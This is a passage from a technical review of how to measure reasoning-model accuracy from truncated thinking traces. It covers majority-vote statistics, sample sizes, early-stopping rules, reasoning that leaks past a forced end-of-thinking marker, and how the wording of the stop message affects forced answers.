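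The results also depend on which traces are included. Zhai and colleagues measured only the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended in a correct answer, which excludes every case where the model reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. Guan and colleagues included all traces and treated the earliest cut with the highest accuracy as the best place to stop. If the model never solves a problem, accuracy is zero at every cut, so the earliest cut counts as the best and the whole trace counts as unnecessary.

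### Settings to report

A report of the measurement should state:

- the model and version, how the researchers accessed it, and whether they copied tokens or text
- the number of problems and of traces per problem, the sampling settings and token limit, and the treatment of traces that reached the limit
- the prompt, including any warning about an early stop
- the cut scheme with its phrase list and merging rule, and what happens to traces that end before a cut
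- the exact stop message, including line breaks and the position of the end-of-thinking marker
- the number of answers per prefix, their temperature and token limit, and the share that reached the limit
- the rule for finding the answer, the test for equivalent forms, and the treatment of ties
- the treatment of invalid answers, and their share at each cut
- which traces enter the averages, and why the researchers left out any others

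## What the majority vote adds and how many samples it needs

Mean forced accuracy estimates the chance that a single forced answer is correct, while a vote estimates which answer the model gives most often from the prefix. With enough answers, the vote almost always picks the most common one, even if the model gives it less than half the time, so the vote is almost always right if that answer is correct and almost always wrong otherwise.

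### Equal means, unequal votes

Take a prefix from which the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. A vote of seven is right when at least four of the seven answers are, which has probability

Σ_{k=4}^{7} C(7, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^{7−k} ≈ 0.71.

If each sampled answer is independently right 60% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of 15 samples is right 79% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, voting does worse than taking a single answer. A vote of seven is then right 29% of the time, and larger votes do even worse.

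A correct answer with probability 0.4 is much more likely to win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered. If six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, the correct one is four times as likely as any of them.

| Chance of each answer | Single answer | Vote of 7 | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.6, one wrong answer 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | near 1 |
| Correct 0.4, one wrong answer 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | near 0 |
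| Correct 0.4, six wrong answers 0.1 each | 0.40 | 0.67 | near 1 |

The last two rows have the same mean accuracy, so you can't predict a vote's accuracy from the mean alone. Mean accuracy and vote accuracy can even move in opposite directions along a trace. For example, if further thinking rules out five of the six wrong answers and leaves the correct one with probability 0.45 and the last wrong one with 0.55, mean accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but a large vote goes from nearly always right to usually wrong.

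Voting also changes nothing when the answers sampled from each prefix don't vary. If half the prefixes always lead to the correct answer and the other half always lead to a wrong one, mean accuracy and vote accuracy are both 0.5, however many answers the researcher samples.

### Ties and small votes

A vote over few samples gives a score between the mean and what a very large vote would give. It therefore understates both how much voting helps when the correct answer is most common and how much it hurts when a wrong answer is.

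With one rival answer and ties broken at random, an even-sized vote is no more accurate than a vote with one fewer sample. A vote of eight has the same accuracy as a vote of seven, and a vote of four the same as a vote of three. The sizes that Qu and colleagues used, 1, 2, 4 and 8, would then be equivalent to 1, 1, 3 and 7. If ties count as wrong, the model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time is right only 59.4% of the time in a vote of eight, so voting appears to lower accuracy slightly, even though it raises accuracy when ties are broken at random.

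Sampling an odd number of answers rules out ties only when there are two candidates. In the case with six scattered wrong answers, a vote of three scores 0.47 if ties are broken at random but 0.35 if they count as wrong, which is below the 0.40 for a single answer. With seven answers, the corresponding scores are 0.67 and 0.58. Letting the earliest answer win a tie is harmless when all the answers come from one prefix, because their order is arbitrary, but it favours shorter prefixes when the answers come from successive ones.

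A single small vote is also noisy. In the toy case, the vote picks 12 because four of the eight samples answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9. If those shares were the model's exact probabilities, a new vote with eight samples would pick 12 only about 63% of the time.

### How many answers to sample

If the chance of a correct forced answer from one prefix is q, the mean of n answers has standard error √(q(1 − q)/n).

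| Answers per prefix | Standard error at q = 0.5 | Standard error at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.027 |

With eight answers and q = 0.5, the interval within two standard errors of the mean runs from about 0.15 to 0.85, which is far too wide to locate a change within a single trace. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

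An accuracy curve averages over many traces, which cancels much of this noise but adds the variation between traces. For T traces on different problems, the variance of the average is

σ²/T + E[q(1 − q)]/(nT),

where σ is the standard deviation of q from trace to trace and E is the average over traces. More answers per prefix shrink only the second term. For example, let q average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35. With 20 traces, the standard error is 0.083 for eight answers per prefix and 0.079 for 128, so sixteen times as many answers buy almost nothing. Keeping eight answers and using 80 traces halves the error to 0.042. Several traces of the same problem are worth less than this, because a hard problem lowers them all.

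A vote needs enough answers to separate the two leading candidates. Let their probabilities be a and b. After p answers, the first leads the second by p(a − b) on average, with variance p[(a + b) − (a − b)²]. For the average lead to equal two standard deviations, p must be about

4[(a + b) − (a − b)²] / (a − b)².

This gives 96 answers when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, 18 when they are 0.4 and 0.1, and 220 in the toy case, where they are 0.5 and 0.375. A vote over eight answers will often pick the wrong winner when two candidates are close, so it is better suited to averaging over many prefixes than to judging a single prefix.

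It also helps to collect more answers than the vote uses. Eight answers allow only one vote of eight, which is either right or wrong, while sixteen allow 12,870 different votes of eight. Averaging over a random selection of these gives a steadier estimate of maj@8, but if the sixteen answers happen to favour the wrong candidate, most of the votes will too.

Large samples take a lot of compute when each trace is cut at many points. Wang, McInerney and colleagues forced 128 answers after every line of reasoning, and they say the traces and answers they released took more than 20,000 hours of GPU time. It is usually better to estimate an average curve with 8 or 16 answers per prefix and as many problems as the available compute allows. A sample of 128 is reasonable when the goal is to find the exact point at which one trace changes its answer.

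Larger votes also bring diminishing returns. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) measured plain votes over complete traces on olympiad-style science problems. A single answer from GPT-OSS-120B was right 33.8% of the time, and voting with enough samples raised this to 50.0%. Reaching three quarters of that gain took 45,000 tokens per problem and reaching 90% took 107,000, but reaching 99% took 2.5 million.

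### Votes that share a prefix, a trace or only a question

Researchers use "majority vote" for at least three procedures, and agreement means something different in each.

| Source of the answers | What they share | What varies | What agreement can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prefix, sampled repeatedly | The question and the whole prefix | The text after the cut | How firmly this prefix fixes the answer |
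| Successive prefixes of one trace | The question and the start of the trace | The length of the prefix and the text after it | How early the trace was heading for this answer |
| Many traces, cut at the same point | The question | The whole trace and the text after it | Which answer the model favours after this much thinking |

All three also share the model, so none of them can rule out a mistake that the model makes consistently.

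The clearest evidence on voting among answers from one prefix comes from finished traces. In *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 complete traces per problem from a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Across their benchmarks, the majority vote was right 66.7% of the time on average with one answer per trace, and 66.8% with four answers per trace, or 64 in total. The three extra answers from each trace mostly repeated the first, so the larger vote still contained only about 16 independent answers. In the extreme case where the answers from a prefix are always all right or all wrong, a vote among them is no more accurate than a single answer.

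In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) generated one trace per problem with greedy decoding and split it at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". After each piece, they let the model continue to a full solution, and then took the most common of the resulting answers. Each continuation could run to 8,192 new tokens, so the model could do a good deal of new thinking from each prefix. They tested seven open-weight models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, comparing the vote with the last answer of the original trace.

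Majority voting raised accuracy over the last answer by up to 13.3 percentage points on the first set and 10 on the second, or four and three of the 30 problems in each. The gains tended to be slightly larger with sampled continuations than with greedy ones. In two settings the vote did worse than the last answer, by two problems in one and one problem in the other. Hammoud and colleagues write that they never observed a case where the last answer was right and the vote was wrong, but accuracy couldn't have fallen in those settings without at least one such case.

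These answers come from prefixes that overlap heavily, so the earlier an error occurs in the trace, the more prefixes contain it. The result also depends on where the trace is divided. If it is split at words like "Wait", a trace that reaches a conclusion after ten pieces and then rechecks it thirty times can supply thirty votes for that conclusion. The vote therefore partly favors the answer the model held at the most truncation points.

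The main weakness is the baseline, a single last answer, which uses far fewer tokens than many continuations. Iwase and colleagues compared voting over truncated traces with a plain vote over complete traces at equal token budgets, using GPT-OSS-20B. Voting over truncated traces scored higher in only one of nine comparisons, by 77.8% to 77.5%. On AIME 2025 with a million tokens per problem, it scored 88.6% and the plain vote scored 89.6%. Most of the gain over the last answer therefore seems to come from using more tokens for a vote, and voting over independent complete traces works at least as well.

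To combine voting along a trace with voting across traces, Liao and colleagues cut each of 16 traces into 16 equal parts and forced one answer after every part. A vote over all 256 answers was right 65.3% of the time, slightly less often than a vote over only the 16 final answers, because the early answers were often wrong. Using only the answers from the last four cuts of each trace raised accuracy to 69.9%. Answers from nearby late cuts evidently differed in useful ways, although repeated answers from the end of the trace did not. They chose the last four cuts after seeing that later cuts were more accurate, so the gain may be smaller on new problems.

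### When independent traces agree on a wrong answer

Independent traces don't share a prefix, but early agreement in a vote across them can still be badly misleading. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated runs of 512 parallel traces on competition problems by drawing from a pool of 4,096 complete traces per problem. Every 2,048 tokens, the study added a stop message to each unfinished trace, allowed up to 50 tokens for an answer, then discarded the answer so the trace could continue unaffected.

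On one problem from HMMT, a mathematics tournament, 89% of the traces from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at first gave the same wrong answer. That answer led until about the middle of the run, when enough traces had switched to the correct answer to put it ahead. With 512 traces, the standard error is only about 1.4 points, so sampling error can't explain the 89% majority. The model was much more likely to give the wrong answer at that stage, and a vote over more traces would have produced the same result.

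A majority can also stay the same for a long time and still be wrong. Parallel-Probe, an earlier rule, stops all the traces once the leading answer has been unchanged for a set number of checks. When Chen and colleagues set that number to three, accuracy on HMMT with the DeepSeek model fell from 70.0% to 34.6%. With the rule's original setting of 14, accuracy held up but the rule saved at most 4%, because most traces ended before reaching 14 checks. Parallel-Probe normally checks every 500 tokens, so checking only every 2,048 may have put it at a disadvantage.

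MARS, the paper's own rule, checks whether the traces still running could overturn the lead. For each one, it estimates the probability that the answer will change before the end and assumes that any change would be the one least favorable to the leader. A trace that switches from the leader to the challenger reduces the leader's margin by two votes, and one that switches from a third answer to the challenger reduces it by one. A trace that leaves the challenger increases the margin by at least one vote. The rule stops when the leader's margin over every challenger, including an answer that no trace has given yet, is at least as large as the expected reduction in that margin.

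Suppose the leading answer has 300 votes, the runner-up has 150 and other answers have 62, with every trace still running. If each trace has a 10% chance of changing its answer, the leading answer's expected loss against the runner-up is 0.1 × (2 × 300 + 62 − 150), or about 51 votes, so its lead of 150 is safe. At a 40% chance, the expected loss is about 205 votes, which exceeds the lead, so the traces should continue no matter how long that answer has led.

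The probabilities come from a small regression model fitted to 16 traces per problem that are run to completion first. It estimates the chance that a trace will change its answer from the trace's length, the language model's confidence, and how often and how recently the answer has changed. In practice, Chen and colleagues also relax the worst-case assumption, because traces that change their answers rarely all switch to the same competing answer. Across three models and three competitions, the rule used 25–47% fewer tokens than a plain vote and lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy. These savings don't account for the tokens in the forced answers, which are few compared with those in the traces. The rule is designed to reproduce the vote over complete traces, so when that vote is wrong, MARS will normally return the same wrong answer sooner.

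### When a repeated answer is evidence

Repetition from a single prefix is more informative if right and wrong answers repeat at different rates. Iwase and colleagues measured these rates and used them to weight a vote, a method they call prefix consistency. They sampled complete traces, cut each one after 75% of its tokens and let the model continue freely once from there. If the new answer matched the original, it received a weight of 1. If the two differed, each received a smaller weight, one eighth in the version that did best on the hardest problems. They then added up each answer's weights over all the traces.

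Five open-weight models were tested on four sets of mathematics and science problems. In all 20 combinations, the model repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones after its reasoning was truncated. On the science set, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. On AIME 2025 the rates were 95.5% and 61.7%, so it repeated most of its wrong answers too.

The position of the cut matters a great deal, as the rates for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 show:

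| Share of the trace kept | Correct answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% | 2.7 |
| 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% | 2.1 |

With a longer prefix, samples are more likely to repeat an answer, whether or not it is correct. Agreement is therefore higher after a late cut, but it is weaker evidence of correctness. Iwase and colleagues still cut at 75% by default, partly because an earlier cut leaves more text to regenerate.

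Weighting can rescue some votes that a plain count loses. Consider a problem with one correct and one wrong answer, where the model is right with probability π. Let r_C and r_W be the rates at which correct and wrong answers repeat. When the two answers from a trace differ, each candidate receives the same weight, so these traces cancel out. The correct answer wins a large vote if π · r_C is greater than (1 − π) · r_W, which is the same as

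π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

A plain vote needs π above 0.5 to pick the correct answer. When correct answers repeat at a rate of 66.0% and wrong ones at 22.3%, the weighted vote needs only about 0.25, so it would pick the correct answer for a model that is right 40% of the time. But these rates are averages over problems, and the advantage disappears on a problem where a wrong answer repeats as reliably as the correct one. The two rates were close for the small model Nemotron2-9B on the science set, at 45.0% and 37.5%, and the method saved no tokens there.

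Prefix consistency reached 99% of the plain vote's gain with 4.6 times fewer tokens at the median, and 21 times fewer at best. The best case was GPT-OSS-120B on the science set, where the plain vote used most of its 2.5 million tokens to gain the last 1.5 points of accuracy. At a fixed budget of a million tokens, the method raised accuracy there from 49.5% to 50.8%. The gain was larger where a smaller model had more room to improve. The method didn't help where single answers were already nearly as good as the vote, such as Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where it took more tokens than a plain vote. The second answers were no more accurate than the first on average, so the benefit came from weighting the votes rather than from better candidate answers.

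### Early votes against late answers

A vote can improve on a single answer only while the answers vary. They usually vary early in a trace, because the model still has to finish the problem or guess. Once the trace contains a conclusion, the model mostly repeats it. Wang, McInerney and colleagues found that their models often reached a point, well before the end, from which all the forced answers were correct. The forced answers can be just as uniform when the trace has reached a wrong conclusion. In both cases, a vote from that prefix scores almost the same as one answer.

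Comparing an early vote with a single late answer favours the early cut, because the vote removes random errors from the early answers, while the late answer still depends on which complete trace was sampled. Some complete traces end in the right answer and some in a wrong one. Qu and colleagues found that an early vote beat further thinking on long traces, but they matched the number of tokens and not the number of answers.

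An invented problem shows how much this can matter. After 2,000 tokens of thinking, every prefix gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. After 8,000 tokens, each trace has settled on one answer. That answer is correct in 60% of traces, and each of four wrong answers appears in 10%.

| | Single answer | Seven answers from one trace | One answer from each of seven traces |
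|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 2,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Complete trace | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The last 6,000 tokens of thinking raise accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60 for single answers and from 0.67 to 0.90 for votes across traces. An early vote is still more accurate than a late single answer (0.67 against 0.60), but only because the late prefix leaves no variation among answers for a vote to average out.

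A late vote with the same number of samples is a fairer comparison. If the early vote still does better, as it does here, stopping and voting is the better way to finish that one trace. Starting new traces may still be a better use of tokens, so the comparison also needs a vote over complete traces that uses the same total number of tokens.

Liao and colleagues give a formula for the cost. With n traces, H cuts in each and m answers per cut, the total is

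n × (C_thinking + m × H × C_solution),

where C_thinking is the number of thinking tokens in a trace and C_solution the number in one answer. If each answer in the example takes 500 tokens, the early vote from one trace costs 2,000 + 7 × 500 = 5,500 tokens, less than the 8,500 for one complete trace and its answer. Seven complete traces cost 59,500. The same budget pays for 23 short traces with one forced answer each, and a vote over those would be right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the vote over seven complete traces. At this price, the extra thinking in each trace brings no advantage.

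The budget would also cover 115 answers from a single early prefix. These would do even better in the example, but only because the example assumes that no prefix contains a mistake yet. To check for a mistake in the prefix, a researcher can spread the same number of forced answers over several traces and see whether the vote improves.

Voting over complete traces also needs care, because traces that hit the token limit may contain no answer. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) examines a vote over five runs across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was larger where single runs hit the limit more often, with a correlation of 0.72. Qwen3.6-plus never hit the limit, and its gains were among the smallest, between 0.7 and 5.7 points. Blank answers can't win such a vote, so part of the apparent benefit of agreement is a better chance that at least one run finishes. Forcing an answer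 from every unfinished trace before counting the votes removes most of this effect and takes much less compute than sampling the trace again.

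## Reasoning that continues after the forced stop

A stop message closes the thinking block, but the model can keep reasoning in its answer. If it needs another 3,000 tokens to solve a problem and writes them after the stop message, the accuracy curve shows the problem as solved at the cut, even though the model did part of the work later.

### Longer answers after earlier cuts

Wu and colleagues measured both the accuracy and the length of forced answers. Their main experiments tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2 on questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They cut each trace at points from 10% to 90% of its length and compared two stop messages. One was the end-of-thinking marker alone, and the other was a template that also opened a box for mathematics or a code block for programming.

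When Wu and colleagues only closed the thinking block, accuracy didn't drop much, even with the trace cut off halfway. But on AIME and LiveCodeBench, early cuts often led to longer answers, some ten times as long as those after complete thinking. The researchers call this reasoning leakage.

When the stop message also opened an answer box, the mathematics answers became shorter and less accurate. Wu and colleagues describe the drop as sharp on their project page. Both stop messages followed the same cuts, so the gap in accuracy comes from the answer phase, not the thinking before it. Some of the gap may come from the abrupt format rather than from the lost chance to keep reasoning.

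Opening a code block had little effect, because the models went on reasoning in the comments. In one printed example, the program has to decide for each road on a map whether closing it would lengthen the shortest route. The model writes the usual shortest-path code, then dozens of comment lines in which it proposes conditions, tests them on the sample input and rejects them, at one point writing "So I'm stuck again."

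Leakage can also occur after the model gives an answer. On the question about ages, the small Qwen3 model boxed 12, worked through the problem, and then boxed 24, the correct answer. The working changed the result, although Wu and colleagues describe it as reasoning after the fact.

A 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 leaked less than the 8-billion one, and GPT-OSS-120B leaked less than GPT-OSS-20B, though Wu and colleagues still found leakage in GPT-OSS-120B.

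Leakage changes the shape of an accuracy curve as well as its height. Early cuts leave the most work undone, so they gain the most from a long answer phase. This raises the left end of the curve and makes the later thinking look less useful than it was. Wu and colleagues similarly object that published plots of accuracy against thinking tokens treat the answer's length as small and nearly constant.

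Model developers have met the same problem. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model that wrote longer answers to "compensate" for restricted thinking and often repeated the closing marker when its thinking budget was short. Both effects disappeared once NVIDIA included truncated traces in the fine-tuning data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes similar training for a later model, in which NVIDIA cut 3% of the reasoning traces at random budgets and followed each with the original answer. Wu and colleagues still found reasoning leakage in that later model, so researchers should check for it even in models trained to stop on demand.

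### A second end-of-thinking marker

A repeated closing marker is a convenient sign of leakage because a program can count it. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted these repeats in four open-weight models on 2,087 questions from five mathematics and science benchmarks. They used two stopping rules to decide where to cut the reasoning. DEER checks the model's confidence at each "Wait", with a threshold of 0.95. DynaSoR asks for a trial answer every 256 tokens and stops when three in a row agree. After each cut, they inserted the closing marker and let the model write its answer.

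| Model | Second marker with DEER | Second marker with DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models differ too much for size alone to explain it, and Koh and colleagues suggest that training also matters. No model wrote a second marker after closing its thinking on its own.

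The repeats became more common as the cut removed more of the trace. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500 with DEER, the rate was low when the cut removed less than 20% of the thinking and about 40% when it removed more than 90%. Repeats were also more common when the trial answer at the cut was wrong, with a rate of 76.6% for QwQ-32B on MATH-500. Leakage is therefore concentrated in cases where the prefix had not yet led to the right answer, which is also where it can distort the score most.

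To see what the model was writing, Koh and colleagues split each affected answer at its last repeated marker. With DEER on the AIME, the DeepSeek model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before that marker and 463 after it, with a median of 22 "Wait"s before it and none after it. These figures come from only eight problems, but the 99 affected answers on MATH-500 show a weaker version of the same pattern, with medians of 836 tokens before the marker and 405 after it.

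Across 168 affected answers from all five benchmarks, the length of the first part correlated with the amount of thinking the cut had removed (0.67). The length of the second part correlated with the length of the answer the model gives when its thinking isn't cut short (0.71). In these cases the model seems to have continued its thinking, closed it again and then answered normally.

A model can keep reasoning after the forced stop without writing a second marker, so a low rate of second markers doesn't show that it stopped cleanly. With DEER, Qwen3-14B wrote "Wait" in 70 of its answers, but only 27 of those contained a second marker. When it had to answer from an empty prefix, it never repeated the marker, but the extra work showed in the length of its answers, which averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after a complete trace.

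Preventing the repeat doesn't stop the reasoning either. When Koh and colleagues set the probability of a second marker to zero for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its answers grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens on average, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%.

### Increasing attention to the marker

Koh and colleagues suspected that models keep reasoning partly because they give the inserted marker too little weight. To produce each new token, a language model combines information from the earlier ones, using many components called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

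w_j = e^{s_j} / Σ_k e^{s_k}.

The intervention adds a constant α to the inserted marker's attention score, in every head and layer, while the model writes its answer. The prefix stays the same. With α = 4, this multiplies the marker's attention weight by e⁴, or about 55, before rescaling. A head that had given the marker 1% of its attention would give it about 36%.

For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DEER, setting α = 4 reduced the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and shortened the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 667. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%. Adding the same constant to the opening marker, or to a token ten places before the closing marker, produced no clear reduction, and adding it to the token just before the closing marker made the problem worse. The effect therefore depends on attention to the closing marker, not on disturbing attention in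 general.

The average accuracy hides two opposite changes, which appear when the questions are split by whether the original answer had a second marker:

| Benchmark | Second marker originally | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Yes | 99 | 91.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | No | 401 | 86.3% | 89.5% |
| GSM8K | Yes | 44 | 84.1% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K | No | 1,275 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
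| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 18 | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | No | 180 | 50.6% | 52.2% |

On MATH-500, the model lost 12 correct answers among the affected questions and gained 13 among the others, so the total moved only from 437 to 438 out of 500. The extra reasoning evidently made a difference on the affected questions by replacing some of the thinking that the cut had removed, but a researcher who looked only at the total would miss this.

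The intervention changes every head, so it might have harmed the answers in some other way. The gains on the unaffected questions make general damage unlikely, but don't rule out harm to the affected ones. The 79.8% also isn't the accuracy of the prefix alone, because the affected answers still averaged 777 tokens after the intervention, and 19% still contained a second marker.

Average accuracy fell more when the cuts removed more thinking. With DynaSoR, which usually stops sooner than DEER, the same intervention lowered the DeepSeek model's average from 74.0% to 70.0%. The intervention worked less well on QwQ-32B, where a weaker setting reduced second markers only from 33.9% to 28.0% with DEER. That model writes a second marker on 60.3% of questions even from an empty prefix, which Koh and colleagues take as a sign of a habit learned in training.

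Changing the stop message has much the same effect as modifying the model's attention, which most researchers won't want to do. On the DeepSeek model's DEER traces, Koh and colleagues inserted a sentence ending "I will now present my final answer" before the marker. Only 0.1% of the answers then had a second marker, and accuracy was 74.6%. Placing an opened box after the marker reduced the average answer to 136 tokens, with an accuracy of 74.2%.

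This last result seems to conflict with the sharp drop that Wu and colleagues found when they opened a box. The choice of cut points probably explains much of the difference. DEER cuts a trace when the model is already confident in a trial answer, while Wu and colleagues cut at fixed fractions of the trace, where the model may not have an answer yet. An accuracy curve needs cuts at fixed fractions, so a researcher can't assume that a template will be as harmless there as it was with DEER.

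### Controls for the answer phase

The simplest way to keep a model from reasoning after the forced stop is to limit the length of its answer. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) allows 10 tokens after an opened box to prevent further reasoning, and *BudgetThinker* (2025) allows 50 after a "Final Answer" heading. Asking for a final answer without a tight limit may not be enough. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

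Whatever the limit, the researcher should record answer lengths at every cut. A median and a high percentile are more informative than a mean alone, which can obscure a few very long answers among many short ones. If answers are much longer after early cuts than after complete traces, leakage is the likely reason.

The token count should also include the answer. With DynaSoR, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 2,284 thinking tokens instead of 4,156, a 45% reduction, but its answers averaged 1,761 tokens instead of 547, so the total fell by only 14%. Koh and colleagues gave the answer phase its own limit, so these answers could run longer than in the original version of the rule. A vote over eight answers of that length would bring the total to about 16,400 tokens, three and a half times as many as a complete run uses.

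In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and included the cost of answering in every comparison. Stopping the models at 1,500 thinking tokens and forcing an answer cost 38.3% as much as letting them finish, and accuracy was 71.7% instead of 76.9%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, which almost never stopped a model early, the same policy cost slightly more than letting them finish.

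They also forced answers with no trace, which gave 53.4%. In an accuracy curve, this empty-prefix baseline must use the same stop message, token limit and sampling settings as the other cuts. Otherwise, the effect of a change in the answer phase can be mistaken for an effect of the prefix.

Results from Koh and colleagues show how high this baseline can be when the answer phase has plenty of room:

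| Model | Accuracy, empty prefix | Answer tokens | Accuracy, complete trace | Thinking and answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.1% | 2,138 | 51.7% | 6,404 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.7% | 1,004 | 76.9% | 4,703 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2% | 2,903 | 83.5% | 6,332 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.7% | 4,794 | 83.1% | 5,504 |

QwQ-32B scored nearly as well without a thinking phase as with one, but its answers were almost as long as its usual thinking. If this model scored 80% after the first tenth of a trace under the same conditions, we would learn almost nothing about that tenth.

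Other studies support the same caution about empty prefixes. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that, as k grew, models that skipped the thinking phase matched or beat the pass@k of the same models with thinking. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) found that models can recover reasoning steps after a prefix that declares the thinking finished.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) distinguishes several ways to turn thinking off: the model's own off switch, instructions that forbid explanation or any reasoning, and an answer that already begins with "The answer is" and an opened box. The off switch alone still lets the model reason in its answer, so it isn't a suitable baseline for truncated traces that end with an answer template.

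The best way to see the effect of the answer phase is to plot two curves from the same prefixes, one with a tight limit and a template and the other with a generous limit. Here is an invented example in which complete traces have 8,000 thinking tokens:

| Thinking tokens kept | Accuracy, 30-token answers | Accuracy, long answers | Average length of long answers | Total tokens with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
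| 0 | 12% | 55% | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 62% | 2,600 | 4,600 |
| 4,000 | 52% | 68% | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| 8,000 | 74% | 75% | 500 | 8,500 |

With long answers, the first 2,000 tokens of thinking add only 7 points of accuracy, from 55% with no thinking to 62%. Looking only at how close 62% is to the final 75% would overstate how much those tokens contribute. With short answers, they add 18 points, and accuracy keeps rising steadily to the end of the trace.

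Neither difference measures exactly how much work the prefix contains. When the model can write a long answer, it compensates for a shorter prefix by writing more, which makes the prefix look less useful than it was. When it has to answer briefly, it may fail to state something it could have worked out in a line or two.

A different model can also choose the answer without writing anything. Wang, Xue and colleagues gave truncated traces to Jev, a model that scores a fixed set of options directly. On questions where the limit had interrupted the thinking, Jev chose correctly 64.8% of the time when given the whole prefix, compared with 56.4% for the original models' forced answers. Jev can't continue the reasoning in its answer, but it can use its own knowledge. It scored 68.0% on the full set when given only the questions, so its accuracy doesn't show what the original models could answer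 from the prefix.

### When a short derivation belongs to the answer

Much of this is arguably not leakage. A normal answer to a mathematics problem includes a solution, and a model that has found the right method may need a few lines to carry it out. In the example of the hall with 14 rows of seats, writing out the last subtraction is a reasonable way to state the result. A 10-token limit would then test the model's mental arithmetic as well as its progress in the trace.

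The objection is reasonable, and there is no clear boundary between finishing a calculation and continuing to think. A practical compromise is to base the answer limit on the length of the model's ordinary answers. If 95% of its answers after complete traces are under 900 tokens, a limit of 900 at every cut leaves room for a normal solution but not for several thousand tokens of renewed searching. A solution of normal length can still contain new work, so the empty prefix is still necessary.

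A tight limit is right for testing whether the answer is already available from the prefix. A generous limit, like Qu and colleagues' 4,096 tokens, is better for finding out what a user would get by stopping the model there, as long as the researcher counts the tokens used.

Programming needs different treatment because the answers are long. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* leaves coding benchmarks out of its comparison with forced answers, since a 10-token limit could cut off the code. Researchers could include them by counting comment tokens separately from code and comparing the results with a second run whose stop message specifies code without comments. This would catch the kind of leakage that Wu and colleagues found, but it would miss any reasoning the model does in the code itself.

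## Whether a forced answer shows what the model had worked out

A tight limit on the answer phase leaves a model little room to redo its reasoning there, but a short forced answer can still poorly reflect what the model had worked out by the cut. The model has to answer after the stop message even if it has not found an answer, so it may guess or repeat a number it wrote just before the cut, which can make the prefix look more advanced than it is. It may also give a wrong answer to a problem it was about to solve, which makes the prefix look less advanced.

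### Answers that change with the wording

To test for guessing, Mo and colleagues forced an answer from each prefix twice, with a different stop message each time. Their own message opens an answer box, and the other came from CertaIndex, an existing stopping rule. They did this every 64 tokens along 652 traces from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, working on competition problems.

The two wordings gave different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the last third. A model that had settled on an answer, even a wrong one, should usually give it in response to either wording, so many early forced answers seem to be reactions to the stop message and not conclusions the model had reached. Some of the disagreement probably comes from formatting and, if Mo and colleagues sampled the answers, from sampling noise. They don't report using the same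 wording twice, which would have measured that noise, but the 16% in the last third, where most traces have settled, gives a rough idea of how much noise and formatting contribute.

Over all 46,360 pairs of answers, accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points between the two stop messages. Two accuracy curves can therefore look nearly identical even when the answers often differ, presumably because many early answers are wrong under either wording.

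Other wordings can matter much more. Wang and Zhu cut off Qwen3-32B's traces on 100 MATH-500 problems after the first tenth and tried five stop messages. Forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% depending on the message. The worst wording was a request for a bare number, and the best was close to how the model normally introduces a boxed answer.

### What early wrong answers consist of

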